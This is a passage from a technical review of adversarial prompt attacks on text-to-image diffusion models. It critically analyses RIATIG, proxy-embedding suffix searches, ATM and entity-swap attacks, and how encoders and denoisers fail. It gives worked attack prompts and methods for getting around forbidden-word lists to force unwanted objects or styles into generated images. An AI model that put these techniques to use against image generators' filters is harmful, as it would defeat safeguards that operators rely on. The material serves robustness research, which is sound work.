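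A genetic search avoids the gradient problem. *RIATIG* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) started from an unrelated sentence, made 300 altered versions of it, and generated a picture from each. It chose as parents of the next generation the versions whose pictures were most similar to a target picture, as measured with CLIP's image encoder. Mutations misspelled words, split them with spaces, replaced letters with lookalike digits or swapped in related words. The final text had to differ from the target's caption, but it didn't have to resemble any clean prompt. One result was "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe", for a picture of a clock flying in a blue sky. RIATIG succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 attempts on each of six image generators, none of them Stable Diffusion. In a larger test on two of the six, it succeeded in 42 and 45 of 50 attempts.

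### Words the search may not use

Before the search begins, Zhang, Wang and Liu remove all non-English tokens from the vocabulary to keep the prompts readable. To keep the search from ending at "pizza", they also find the ten words nearest to the target in Word2Vec, a model that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and remove every token that occurs in those words.

The ban covers only ten terms, and the list for pizza evidently omits "pepperoni", which appears in several of the successful prompts. "A nematode is burrowing deep in the garden soil" produces a toucan after the search adds "pelican", and adding "spitfire" produces a warplane. For the sketch style, one successful suffix is "drawing". Someone who reads "toppings pepperoni" at the end of a sentence about a museum could probably guess that the picture contains pizza.

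It's hard to call these cases failures of the text encoder, because "pepperoni" does suggest pizza, and an encoder that ignored the word would be worse. The list of forbidden words failed, as did whatever let the pizza replace the dome. The missing control is to have a person add the first related word that comes to mind. If "pepperoni" chosen by hand works as often as the optimized suffix, then the search has automated word association. That would still be useful to know, but it would reveal less about the model.

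The attack is also easier to notice than its formal conditions suggest. In their later survey, Zhang and colleagues criticise attacks that add a noise word to the prompt because a defender can easily detect the word, and the same criticism applies to many of these suffixes.

### How often the object appears

Zhang, Wang and Liu used ChatGPT to write 100 clean prompts of at most 12 words, each about a different object, like "A lion roars majestically in the heart of the savannah". The ten targets were rooster, toucan, mushroom, pizza, tractor, warplane, panda, peony, vampire and zombie. They generated ten pictures for each of the 1,000 pairs of prompt and target, with 25 denoising steps per picture.

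They report two success rates. The first, acc-avg, is the share of all pictures that the classifier labels as the target. The second, acc-K, is in their words the rate at which "the first K adversarial images" get the right label. This must mean at least one of the K images, because a rate that required all K would fall as K grows, and in the paper it rises or stays level.

| Edit | Attack | Share of pictures | At least one in 5 | At least one in 10 |
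|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean prompt | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Substitution | Word changes (Du and colleagues) | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Substitution | Genetic search (RIATIG) | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Substitution | Proxy embedding | 25.7% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Suffix | Word changes (Du and colleagues) | 0.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Suffix | Genetic search (RIATIG) | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Suffix | Proxy embedding | 17.9% | 29.8% | 35.1% |

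The clean prompts almost never produce the target, so the attack's success rate needs little correction for images that would have shown it anyway. The search also never uses the test images, so it did not select suffixes that just happened to work on particular seeds.

The averages hide how uneven the success is. In the suffix attack, 17.9% of pictures show the target. If every pair had that same chance, the share of pairs with at least one success in ten pictures would be

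$$1 - (1 - 0.179)^{10} \approx 86\%$$

The paper reports that 35.1% of pairs produce the target in at least one of ten pictures. The success rate across all pairs is 17.9%, so the pairs that succeed at least once do so in about 51% of their pictures on average (17.9 divided by 35.1). The other two thirds or so never produce the target. The rates for five pictures fit this pattern, because doubling the number of pictures adds only five percentage points. For substitution, 95% of pairs would succeed at least once if every pair had the same chance, but only 44.8% do, with an average success rate of 57% among them.

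The paper doesn't report separate success rates for the ten targets, so it is unclear why some pairs work and others don't. For some targets, the search may have access to words that suggest the target more strongly. Or the search may get stuck on some pairs, in which case a second run from another starting point would raise the total number of successes. If success depends mostly on the target, the 1,000 pairs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they contain only ten targets.

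The attack improves with room to work. These are its rates when it may change less of the prompt:

| What the attack may change | Share of pictures | At least one in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 token | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Add 2 tokens | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Add 3 tokens | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Add 4 tokens | 14.9% | 30.3% |
| Add 5 tokens | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| Replace prepositions | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Replace adjectives and adverbs | 4.0% | 8.3% |
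| Replace verbs | 6.8% | 14.7% |
| Replace prepositions, adjectives and adverbs | 7.9% | 18.5% |
| Replace prepositions and verbs | 14.7% | 27.6% |
| Replace verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 15.9% | 29.3% |
| Replace all of these | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Zhang, Wang and Liu conclude that verbs play "a pivotal role in the semantic structure of a prompt", but their result could also come from the number of words replaced. The prompts follow a fixed pattern in which the verb often takes up two words, so replacing it often gives the search two positions instead of one. For example, "is docked" can become "ghoul nun". In the suffix results, adding a second position triples the success rate. The tagger also makes mistakes. In one of the examples meant to replace only verbs, "ocean waves" became "ocean cryptocurrency", although "waves" is a noun there. A fair comparison would replace the same number of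 words from each class.

The best number of tokens is also unsettled. Wen and colleagues found that longer prompts always lowered the CLIP loss, but the pictures stopped improving after about 16 tokens. Zhang, Wang and Liu stopped at five to keep the prompt recognisable, though their success rates were still rising.

### Changing the style and keeping the object

A style attack steers the image toward animation, oil painting, sketch or watercolor. The reference pictures show various subjects in the target style, and the search uses the same matching loss. The image must still show the original object, such as a dalmatian chasing a ball, but the search on its own tends to damage it.

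To protect the dalmatian, Zhang, Wang and Liu first estimate which dimensions of the prompt's embedding represent it. They write $L$ copies of the prompt in which another object takes its place, such as a ladybug or a white wolf, and compare embeddings one dimension at a time:

$$mask_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{l=1}^{L} \operatorname{sign}\big(f_{x,j} - f_{l,j}\big) > 9, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

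where $f_x$ is the embedding of the clean prompt and $f_l$ that of copy $l$. A second loss then penalises any change on the marked dimensions, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $f$ belongs to the adversarial prompt:

$$L_{mse} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert f_x \odot mask - f \odot mask \big\rVert_2^2$$

The search minimises $L_{match} + L_{mse}$.

This resembles the vote that Zhuang and colleagues used to find the dimensions for a bicycle, but their search changed the marked dimensions to erase the object, while this one is meant to leave them unchanged. Swapping one object for another also avoids the difference in length that affected their sentence pairs.

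The mask also has weaknesses. It marks a dimension only if the dalmatian scores higher than the other objects, so it leaves unprotected any dimension where the dalmatian always scores lower, though that is just as characteristic. And every comparison uses the same clean prompt, so the votes aren't independent. Suppose $L$ is ten, as the threshold of 9 suggests. If the eleven embeddings fell in random order on some dimension, the clean prompt would rank highest with probability 1/11, or 9%. With Zhuang and colleagues' ten separate pairs, only about 0.2% of dimensions would pass by chance.

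There were 400 pairs of prompt and style. The last column of the table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier still detects the original object.

| Edit | Attack | Share in target style | At least one in 10 | Object kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean prompt | 3.7% | 17.5% | 93.2% |
| Substitution | Word changes (Du and colleagues) | 5.4% | 26.2% | 88.5% |
| Substitution | Genetic search (RIATIG) | 6.8% | 24.5% | 87.7% |
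| Substitution | Proxy embedding | 10.6% | 29.8% | 85.7% |
| Substitution | Proxy embedding, no mask | 30.1% | 54.5% | 68.4% |
| Suffix | Word changes (Du and colleagues) | 5.4% | 24.0% | 88.8% |
| Suffix | Genetic search (RIATIG) | 6.2% | 23.5% | 90.9% |
| Suffix | Proxy embedding | 10.5% | 28.3% | 87.8% |
| Suffix | Proxy embedding, no mask | 39.3% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

With no attack, 17.5% of pairs already yield at least one picture in the target style, so the suffix attack with its mask accounts for about 11 points of its roughly 28% success rate. It beats the older attacks by only four or five points.

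Zhang, Wang and Liu describe a trade-off in which the mask lowers the success rate somewhat but preserves more objects. Their definition requires the new style and the old object in the same picture, but the paper reports the two rates separately. If both rates cover the same pictures, the overlap can still be bounded. In the suffix attack without the mask, 39.3% of pictures have the style and 71.4% have the object. These add up to 110.7%, so at least 10.7% must have both. With the mask, only 10.5% have the style, so at most 10.5% can have both. Even in the worst case, then, the attack without the mask meets the full definition slightly more often, and probably much more often. If style and object were independent, 28% of pictures would have both without the mask and 9% with it.

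### How far to trust the comparison

The classifier used on all these pictures was also a CLIP model, so a mistaken association in CLIP could help a suffix during both the search and the evaluation. The evaluation was still partly independent of the search, because the denoiser had to produce an image that CLIP would recognise.

More seriously, the paper doesn't list the labels the classifier could choose from. ImageNet's standard list has no vampire or zombie, so the classifier must have used another list, and a short list would make success easy. For example, a prompt that ends in "pelican" may well produce a picture of a pelican. If the list contains "toucan" but not "pelican", the classifier could label that picture a toucan, and the attack would count as a success. The clean prompts' rate of 0.1% doesn't rule this out, because pictures of worms in garden soil rarely look like any bird.

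The Fréchet inception distance, which doesn't depend on CLIP, also supports the result. Between the attacked pictures and the reference pictures, it is 87.3 for the suffix attack and 81.4 for substitution, against 96 to 97 for the older attacks. The pictures did move towards the target, but a lower distance doesn't show that they depict it. If the target is a toucan, for example, a pelican would also be closer than a worm. Liu and colleagues had tested for the target more carefully. They searched with CLIP but judged the pictures with ViLT, a different model, which had to pick the target's caption out of 100.

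The two older attacks were also designed for other tasks. Du and colleagues built theirs to make an object disappear. Under the matching loss with suffixes, its average similarity to the reference pictures was only 0.202, against 0.318 for the proxy embedding. RIATIG does well when it may misspell the target, as in "colck", but the rules here forbid words near the target and require the prompt to keep the nouns of an unrelated sentence. Its fall from around 90% to below 5% mostly reflects this harder task. The table shows that the proxy embedding suits this task far better than either older attack.

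Zhang, Wang and Liu credit gradients for their lead over the genetic search, but a comparison by Williams and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They tested several ways of recovering a prompt from a picture, and one gradient method, greedy coordinate gradient, did no better than random search. Both found nearly their best prompt within 25 steps and then stalled. PEZ improved more slowly but ended up with pictures closer to the originals than either. The advantage may therefore come more from the continuous copy, which lets the search keep exploring, than from gradients themselves. A random search with the same matching loss and forbidden words would have been a better baseline than RIATIG.

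The same experiments indicate that improving the matching loss improves the pictures only up to a point. Every optimizer found strings with higher CLIP similarity to the picture than the prompt that had produced it. Yet the closest pictures came from a method in which a vision-language model writes and revises ordinary descriptions, and its prompts had lower CLIP similarity than any optimizer's. The object attacks hint at the same problem. Suffix prompts were closer to the reference pictures than substitution prompts (0.318 against 0.282) but produced the target less often. This may be because substitution removes some of the original words, leaving less in the prompt to compete with the target.

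An attacker with access to the denoiser could use a better signal to optimize the prompt. *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* (2023) optimizes it through the diffusion process rather than through CLIP alone. On 500 photographs, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images generated from its prompts had a similarity of 0.77 to the originals, compared with 0.72 for PEZ. The gain is modest and the task is different, but the result suggests that some object attacks fail because the attacker has limited access to the model rather than because the model is resistant.

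Later work has also tried to replace the nearest-token step. *EDITOR* (2025) first optimizes an embedding to match a picture, then uses a separate model to translate the embedding into text, which gives more readable prompts than earlier methods. But it was built to recover prompts rather than hide them, so it would most likely translate an embedding close to pizza as "pizza". An attacker would still need a list of forbidden words and would still depend on "pepperoni" not being on it.

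## What happens inside the encoder and the denoiser when an attack succeeds

Adding "toppings pepperoni" to a prompt about a museum produced a pizza. The cause could lie in the added words, in how the text encoder represented them, or in what the denoiser did with that representation. Zhang, Wang and Liu looked for it in the successful prompts from their own object attack and made three observations:

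- When words directly tied to the target are off limits, foreign words, abbreviations, double meanings and indirect associations can still produce it.
- The target appears more often if CLIP itself would classify the adversarial prompt as the target.
- The target appears more often if its outline is already visible in the attention map of the first denoising step.

### Indirect words

The claim about words rests on four examples. Adding "pollo", Spanish for chicken, produced a rooster, although the search was supposed to exclude non-English tokens. "Spitfire", which can describe something that spits fire but is also the name of a British Second World War fighter, produced a warplane. "Pizz" produced a pizza, and "deere", from the manufacturer John Deere, produced a tractor.

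Four examples show that such words can work, but not how much of the attack's success they explain, because the paper doesn't count how many successful suffixes contain one. A link is also easy to find once you know the target. Zhang, Wang and Liu explain "pizz" as a colloquial abbreviation, but it may work because it is most of the word "pizza". A better test would be to ask people to guess the target from the suffix alone. If they guessed right much more often for successful suffixes than for failed ones, indirect meaning would be a good explanation.

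As with "pepperoni", there is a good case that a model isn't making a mistake when it draws a plane for "spitfire", because the word does name a plane. On this view, the image is a correct response to an odd prompt.

An illustrator given a description of a museum followed by "spitfire" might draw a plane above the museum, or ask what the last word was for, but wouldn't leave out the museum. Stable Diffusion's decision to draw the plane is therefore defensible, but omitting the museum is an error. Zhang, Wang and Liu point out this kind of omission in the example that opens their paper, where the original object disappears when the rooster appears. Their success rate doesn't distinguish adding the target from replacing the original object, because the classifier gives each picture a single label. The style attacks are the only ones for which they measured whether the original object survived.

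### Prompts that CLIP assigns to the target

To test the claim about the encoder, Zhang, Wang and Liu used CLIP to classify the adversarial prompts from their text alone. CLIP put some of them in the target category, so it could classify a sentence about a museum as "pizza". The table compares the success rate of these prompts with that of the full set. A prompt counts as successful if at least one of ten pictures shows the target. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two.

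| Tokens added | Success, all prompts | Success, prompts CLIP assigns to the target | Largest possible share of such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 60.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 57.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 73.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 70.3% | 43% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 74.3% | 47% |
| Average | 21.8% | 66.9% | |

The paper doesn't report how many prompts passed CLIP's test, but the success rates set a limit. If a share $s$ of all prompts passed and a fraction $p_c$ of those succeeded, they alone contribute $s\,p_c$ to the overall success rate $p$. So

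$$s \leq \frac{p}{p_c}$$

The row for one added token is weak evidence by itself because at most 80 of the 1,000 prompts can have passed, and a rate of exactly 60.0% could come from as few as five prompts.

The gap in success rate between prompts that passed and those that didn't is larger than the table shows, because the full set includes the prompts that passed. If 30% of the five-token prompts passed, the other 70% would have succeeded only about 18% of the time, compared with 74% for those that passed.

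But this correlation is with the quantity that the attack optimizes. The search moves the prompt's CLIP embedding towards CLIP embeddings of pizza pictures, and the test then measures whether the prompt's CLIP embedding is closer to "pizza" than to other labels, so a prompt passes mainly because the search went well. The result confirms that the search objective is useful, but it doesn't identify what goes wrong in the encoder.

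About a third of the prompts that CLIP assigns to the target never produced it in ten pictures, even though the embedding of the whole sentence had moved to the target. The cause could be the encoder's outputs at the individual token positions or the denoiser itself.

### The first attention map

An attention map shows how much each region of the image draws on the prompt's tokens through cross-attention. Zhang, Wang and Liu plotted the map from the first downsampling block of the first denoising step, when the latent is still nearly pure noise, and found that it often resembled the outline of the finished picture. They manually inspected all successful prompts with one added token and could recognise the final category from the map in 83.6% of cases.

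They report no such figure for failed prompts, and without one the 83.6% can't support their claim. With one added token, about 48 of 1,000 pairs of prompt and target succeeded. If the map showed the target in 83.6% of those, that is about 40 pairs. If it also showed the target in 5% of the 952 failures, or about 48 pairs, then 46% of the pairs whose map showed the target would be successes, nearly ten times the base rate. If it showed the target in half the failures, that share would fall to 8%. If it showed the target in 83.6% of failures, the map would carry no information about success.

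It's also unclear what was counted, because no whole number out of 48 gives 83.6%. The researchers may have counted individual pictures, of which about 160 succeeded. They don't mention hiding the target from whoever inspected the maps, and it's much easier to see a tractor in a blurry outline if you expect one.

Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, made a similar measurement with a comparison group. They studied ordinary prompts in which one object crowds out another. For example, "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" reliably produces the castle but rarely a coaster. They collected 300 such prompts from image captions and compared them with 300 prompts whose images show both objects. At the first denoising step, attention was much more concentrated on a single token for the crowded-out prompts. The difference was largest in the layers where the latent has its lowest resolution,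 whereas Zhang, Wang and Liu looked at the earliest block.

So the first step does contain some information about which object will appear, but how much depends on the version of Stable Diffusion. In the layers with the clearest difference, the token for the object that appeared received the most attention in 253 of the 300 prompts on version 1.4, but in only 162 on version 2.1, which Zhang, Wang and Liu attacked. Part of this drop may be because Jeong and Lee chose the prompts for their behaviour on 1.4.

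One example also shows that strong early attention to a token doesn't guarantee that its object will appear in the image. In the prompt "The Colosseum Rome Italy Carry-all Pouch", the token "pouch" receives strong attention at the first step. Within the next ten steps, the regions where it receives the most attention shrink rapidly, and the finished picture has no pouch.

Attention maps are even harder to interpret in newer models. In some diffusion transformers, the text encoder is a chat model, which wraps every prompt in the same template. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that most image-to-text attention goes to the template tokens rather than the prompt's words. Interventions showed that these tokens still help maintain the object's identity, because they pick up information that has already entered the image. The attention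 map for the object's own word doesn't show this.

### An attack that goes through the whole generator

Du and colleagues explained failures by the objects involved rather than by the model's components. Their attack, Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), is untargeted. Unlike the searches described so far, it generates a picture at every step and follows the gradient back through the denoiser, which makes it a white-box attack.

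ATM faces the usual problem that words are discrete. It solves it with a Gumbel-softmax, a way of choosing from a list that still has a gradient. For each position $k$ in the prompt, ATM keeps a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. It adds a random number $g_{k,i}$ to each score and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big((\omega_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\omega_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/T\big)}$$

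The denoiser's text encoder then receives a weighted mixture of token embeddings, $\sum_i w_{k,i}E_i$, where $E_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. The temperature $T$ determines how close the mixture is to a single word. Without the random numbers, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the first token has a weight of 99.3%, so the mixture is almost the embedding of a real word, but it still changes smoothly with the scores. The random numbers make the search try different words early on.

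A mask keeps the noun that names the object. ATM generates a picture $x$ from the altered prompt, and a CLIP classifier $h$ scores it against 1,000 categories. If $y$ is the correct category, the loss is

$$\ell = \max\Big(0,\ h(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} h(x)_i + \kappa\Big)$$

The attack's margin loss reaches zero only when the classifier scores some wrong category above the right one by at least $\kappa$, which Du and colleagues set to 30. Two other terms keep the prompt readable by rewarding similarity in meaning to the clean prompt and words that a language model predicts as likely to come next. After 100 steps, ATM draws 100 prompts from the learned weights, generates an image from each and keeps the prompts whose images the classifier gets wrong.

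ATM's success rates therefore depend on what counts as success for a category. Du and colleagues divide the number of successful attacks by 1,000 categories, but they don't specify how many of the 100 draws must succeed. If one is enough, a prompt that succeeds in only 1% of draws would count as a successful attack 63% of the time.

The comparison with random changes on long prompts is also uneven, because the random changes left the prompts more intact, with a text similarity of 0.94 to the originals, compared with 0.84 for ATM. Some of ATM's advantage probably comes from changing more. In its ablation, removing the two readability terms raised success on long prompts from 81.2% to 91.3% but lowered text similarity to 0.37. Success also rose from 68.7% after 50 search steps to 81.2% after 100, then fell to 67.2% after 150, so the headline figure of 81.2% comes from the best of three settings.

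These problems affect the rates more than they affect how Du and colleagues used the prompts. The researchers wanted many failures to study, and they sorted the ones they found into four patterns.

### Objects that form quickly

The first pattern is the one behind the vanishing mountain, which Du and colleagues attribute to the faster formation of the peafowl. To measure speed, they compared the picture at each denoising step with the finished one, using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that reaches 1 when two pictures are identical. If $x_t$ is the picture at step $t$ and $x_0$ the finished one, then

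$$s(t) = \mathrm{SSIM}(x_t, x_0)$$

and the generation speed is how much $s$ rises per step. By this measure, a peafowl did form faster than a mountain. Du and colleagues then generated 1,000 pictures of various categories from the same starting noise. In the early steps most were still far from their final form, but a few were already close. A second measure of visual similarity gave the same spread.

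The spread in speeds is well supported, but the rule that the faster object wins isn't. The rule is illustrated with only one pair, though the speeds already measured could have been used to predict the winner for hundreds of pairs. SSIM also compares whole pictures, so a bird on a plain background may score as fast because the background settles early. With only one picture per category, we can't tell whether a speed is typical of the category or particular to that picture.

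Still, there is a good reason why an early lead should matter. The denoiser works on its own previous output. If a region looks slightly more like a peafowl after one step, its query matches "peafowl" better at the next, and the region then draws more on that token. A toy calculation shows how quickly this can grow. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the attention scores of "peafowl" and "mountain" in some region. With only these two tokens, the share going to "peafowl" is

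$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose each step increases $\Delta$ by the difference between the two shares, $2p-1$. A starting lead of $\Delta = 0.2$ gives "peafowl" 55% of the attention, which grows to 95% after seven steps. The size of the feedback is invented, and the real denoiser has many layers and tokens, but the example shows that an object with a good embedding can still disappear if it starts slightly behind while the outline is forming. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises earlier work that found that the coarse structure of a picture emerges in the early steps.

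Jeong and Lee's measurements show the same pattern. Averaged over their 300 prompts, attention to the losing object fell from the start, while attention to the winning one held steady or rose at first. However, they tracked the two tokens in different layers, so the curves don't show that attention moved directly from one token to the other. Attention to the coaster might also fall because no coaster is forming. The drop would then be an effect of the failure or, in a feedback loop, both an effect and a cause.

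Jeong and Lee tested whether attention causes the imbalance by altering individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They disabled a head by scaling its scores almost to zero, which makes it spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. Disabling one head restored the missing object in 136 of 300 prompts on version 1.4 and in 36 on version 2.1. These counts are generous, since Jeong and Lee tried every head in all 16 layers and counted a prompt as a success if any of them worked. Disabling two or three heads at once mostly damaged the picture on 1.4 and changed little on 2.1. So attention contributes to the outcome, but no small group of heads is responsible.

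### Blends, double meanings and word order

Sometimes the image blends the two objects. "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produced a feather with the outline of a salmon. Du and colleagues attribute such blends to similarity between the objects' coarse shapes. To test this, they ran the first eight of 50 denoising steps with a prompt for the salmon alone, then switched to a prompt for the feather alone. The result closely resembled the image from the combined prompt. When they switched to "magician" instead, no magician appeared.

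This is better evidence than the speed measurement. The text encoder never processed the salmon and the feather together, so it can't have blended them. The denoiser built a feather on an outline it had already laid down. Other pairs, including a weasel with an elephant and a sea lion with a spaniel, behaved the same way in both directions. But the researchers chose the pairs because they blend, and the magician is the only contrasting case they describe. Their formal rule predicts a blend whenever two early outlines differ by less than some threshold, but they never estimate that threshold. A weasel and an elephant aren't obviously similar in shape, so without an estimate the rule could easily be used to explain almost any blend after the fact.

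Their third pattern involves words with two meanings. "A photo of a bat" produced the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produced a wooden bat. A heat map linked the wooden bat to the word "bat", so the word still affected the picture, but with its other meaning. Du and colleagues generated 100 pictures each for "bat", "baseball bat" and "bat and a ball" and compared their CLIP embeddings. Pictures from the last prompt spread over both of the other groups, which suggests that adding the ball moved only some of them towards the second meaning. Similarly, adding "and a traitor" to a prompt for a warthog produced a military vehicle instead of the animal.

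When "ball" follows "bat" in the prompt, Stable Diffusion draws a wooden bat instead of the animal. This has been described as a language model misreading its context. But CLIP's text encoder computes the output at each token from only that token and the ones before it, so its output at "bat" is exactly the same with or without "ball". The change of meaning must come from the outputs at later positions and from how the denoiser combines them with the ambiguous "bat". It is also probably not an error, since most people would expect a wooden bat next to a ball.

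In other models, the encoder can make this mistake. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, studied prompts whose meaning is clear but which still produce the wrong picture, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium" producing baseball bats. Their main test model was FLUX, which uses T5, an encoder whose output at each word depends on the words before and after it. They encoded a phrase such as "bats fly" twice, once as part of the full prompt and once alone, and generated a picture from each encoding of the phrase. In 93% of 110 failures, the picture showed the wrong meaning when the phrase was encoded in the full prompt and the right meaning when it was encoded alone.

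Kaplan and colleagues then repaired the prompt's encoding by replacing the outputs for "bats fly" with those from the phrase alone, leaving the rest of the sentence's encoding unchanged. Wrong meanings fell from 94% to 14% of prompts in one version of FLUX and from 79% to 20% in another. Since the denoiser stayed the same, this is strong causal evidence that the encoder caused the errors in these cases. The 93% applies only to failures that they had selected for ambiguous words. In ordinary prompts, they found that one item's encoding picked up visible content from another in only about 11% of pairs.

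Du and colleagues' fourth pattern, which appears only in their supplement, is about word position. In a long description of clogs, replacing the earlier word "footwear" with another object's name made that object appear, but replacing the later word "Dutch" with the same name still produced clogs. They then put three nouns, including "cat" and "clogs", into the template "A photo of A, B and C" in all six orders.

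Word order can affect CLIP's outputs, but the example doesn't isolate its effect. "Footwear" names the category clogs belong to and "Dutch" doesn't, so replacing "footwear" removes more support for the clogs wherever it appears in the prompt. The pattern as written is also hard to test, because almost any set of results would fit the claim that some nouns depend more on the word before them and others on the word after.

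### Testing the components separately

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to compare the two components directly in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*. Their attacks imitate human error with typing mistakes ("rde" for "red"), lookalike characters and spellings that sound the same. The search first deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the pictures most. It then generates five randomly altered versions of the most important word, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word if necessary.

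The main experiment used 100 prompts from each of four collections. Two or three typing errors lowered the average CLIP score by 4.4 to 6.5 points on a scale of 100. Human judges rated how well each picture matched its text, and an attack counted as successful if its picture scored more than one point below the original. The typing errors succeeded for 77% to 84% of prompts, excluding prompts where the attack improved the rating by more than one point.

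To find out which component was being misled, Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of objective. One attacks only the encoder by making the CLIP embedding of the altered text as different as possible from that of the original. Another is meant to attack only the diffusion process. It maximises

$$D = \Big[\alpha\, g(c') - \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i)\Big]\cdot g(c)$$

where $c$ is the clean prompt, $c'$ the altered one, $g$ and $h$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, $x_i$ are the $N$ pictures from $c'$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. The first term keeps the altered text close to the original, and the second moves the pictures away from it. The third kind, used in their main attacks, looks for any change in the pictures and doesn't protect the text embedding.

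Researchers altered between 0% and 80% of the words and plotted the similarity between the pictures and the clean text against the similarity between the altered and clean text. The slope of the line should show how much the pictures change when the text embedding changes by a given amount.

Their account of the slopes is inconsistent. They write that attacking only the encoder gives the largest slope and attacking only the diffusion process the smallest. In their numerical example, for typing errors, the order is reversed, with 0.21 for the encoder and 0.46 for the diffusion process. They also put the largest difference between the two at 0.15, but these values differ by 0.25. The example agrees with their conclusion that attacking the diffusion process changes the pictures more for the same change in the text, so the error is probably in their statement about which slope is largest. If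 0.46 is a misprint for 0.36, the difference would be 0.15 as they state, but that is a guess. With the published values, a 20-point fall in text similarity would go with a 4-point fall in picture similarity under the encoder attack and a 9-point fall under the diffusion attack.

Even with the right numbers, the experiment wouldn't show which component is at fault. The diffusion objective rewards prompts whose images change while their text embeddings don't, so it selects for a steep slope. The result does show that such prompts exist, but every alteration still passes through the encoder, and the text similarity measures only CLIP's single embedding. A typo could leave that embedding nearly unchanged and still distort the encoder outputs that the denoiser receives. The encoder would then be responsible for what Gao and colleagues count as an attack on the diffusion process.

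To isolate the denoiser's role, Jeong and Lee trained versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 on a new concept, such as a particular castle, while keeping the text encoder frozen. Each version was trained on 120 pictures, in sets that ranged from nearly identical to fairly varied. The less varied the pictures, the more the new concept tended to crowd out other objects in later prompts. Versions of the same model received identical embeddings for the same prompt, so the difference must come from the denoiser. The result also links the failures to a bias towards certain objects.

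Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) also intervened on the denoiser in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. With prompts such as "red square is below and to the right of the blue circle", blocking one attention head's access to the words for the spatial relation cut the share of correct layouts from 67% to 33%. Blocking other heads had hardly any effect. The correct text information was still available, but the picture was wrong because one part of the denoiser couldn't use it. Spatial relations seem to depend on a specific head here, which differs from the crowding-out that Jeong and Lee studied.

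Both components can therefore fail independently. The evidence points to the encoder for wrong meanings in FLUX, and mostly to the denoiser for missing and blended objects in Stable Diffusion. The pizza that replaced the museum looks more like a missing object than a misunderstood word, because adding a suffix after the words about the museum doesn't change CLIP's outputs for those words. But the encoder may also contribute. Kaplan and colleagues found that CLIP, unlike T5, concentrates most of a prompt's meaning in one summary token. This token is the end marker, which comes after the suffix, so a few added tokens could change the strongest part of the encoding and leave only the weaker parts intact.

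Kaplan and colleagues' method of replacing outputs would work on adversarial suffixes, though neither they nor Jeong and Lee tested them. One could encode the museum prompt with and without "toppings pepperoni", then give the denoiser the suffixed version with its end-marker and padding outputs replaced by those from the clean prompt. If the museum came back, the altered summary in those outputs was the main cause. If the pizza remained, the outputs at the two added words would be enough to displace the museum, even though the outputs at the museum's own words had not changed.

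## Why swapping two objects works in one direction and fails in the other

Some targets are much easier to reach than others, even when the clean prompt and the target differ by a single noun. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues found this by running each attack in both directions in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They failed in all ten attempts to turn "A swan swimming in a lake" into a picture of a horse swimming in a lake, but succeeded in nine of ten attempts to turn the horse into the swan.

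In entity swapping, the attacker leaves the clean prompt unchanged and adds a five-token suffix to get a picture of the same scene with one object replaced by another. For example, "A backpack in a forest titanic tycoon cottages caleb dojo" was meant to produce a cabin in a forest. The task suits a comparison of the two directions because both use the same scene and the same two objects, and only the object named in the clean prompt changes. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for the base version of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

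### One score for both directions

Zhang, Wang and Liu's search used CLIP's single embedding of the prompt, which the denoiser doesn't receive. Shahgir and colleagues compared what it does receive. They joined the text encoder's outputs at all 77 positions into one long list of numbers, $\mathcal{H}(x)$. If $x^S$ is the clean prompt (the source), $x^T$ the target prompt and $x$ the prompt with its suffix, the search maximises

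$$S(x) = w_t \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^T), \mathcal{H}(x)\big) - w_s \cos\big(\mathcal{H}(x^S), \mathcal{H}(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the prompt towards the target and the second pushes it away from the source. Both weights were 1 in the experiments. Writing $\hat h$ for the same lists scaled to length one, the score becomes

$$S(x) = \hat h(x) \cdot \big(\hat h(x^T) - \hat h(x^S)\big)$$

Exchanging source and target only changes the sign of the difference in brackets. The reverse attack therefore covers the same distance in the opposite direction, so the formula doesn't make either the swan or the horse an easier target. The asymmetry must come from what a suffix can do to each clean prompt, or from the denoiser.

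The formula can also give an encoding that overshoots the target prompt a higher score than the target prompt itself. If the source and target prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the target prompt scores only 0.2, while a vector pointing in the direction from source to target would score 0.63. Real tokens may never reach that score, but a high score doesn't guarantee an encoding like the target prompt's.

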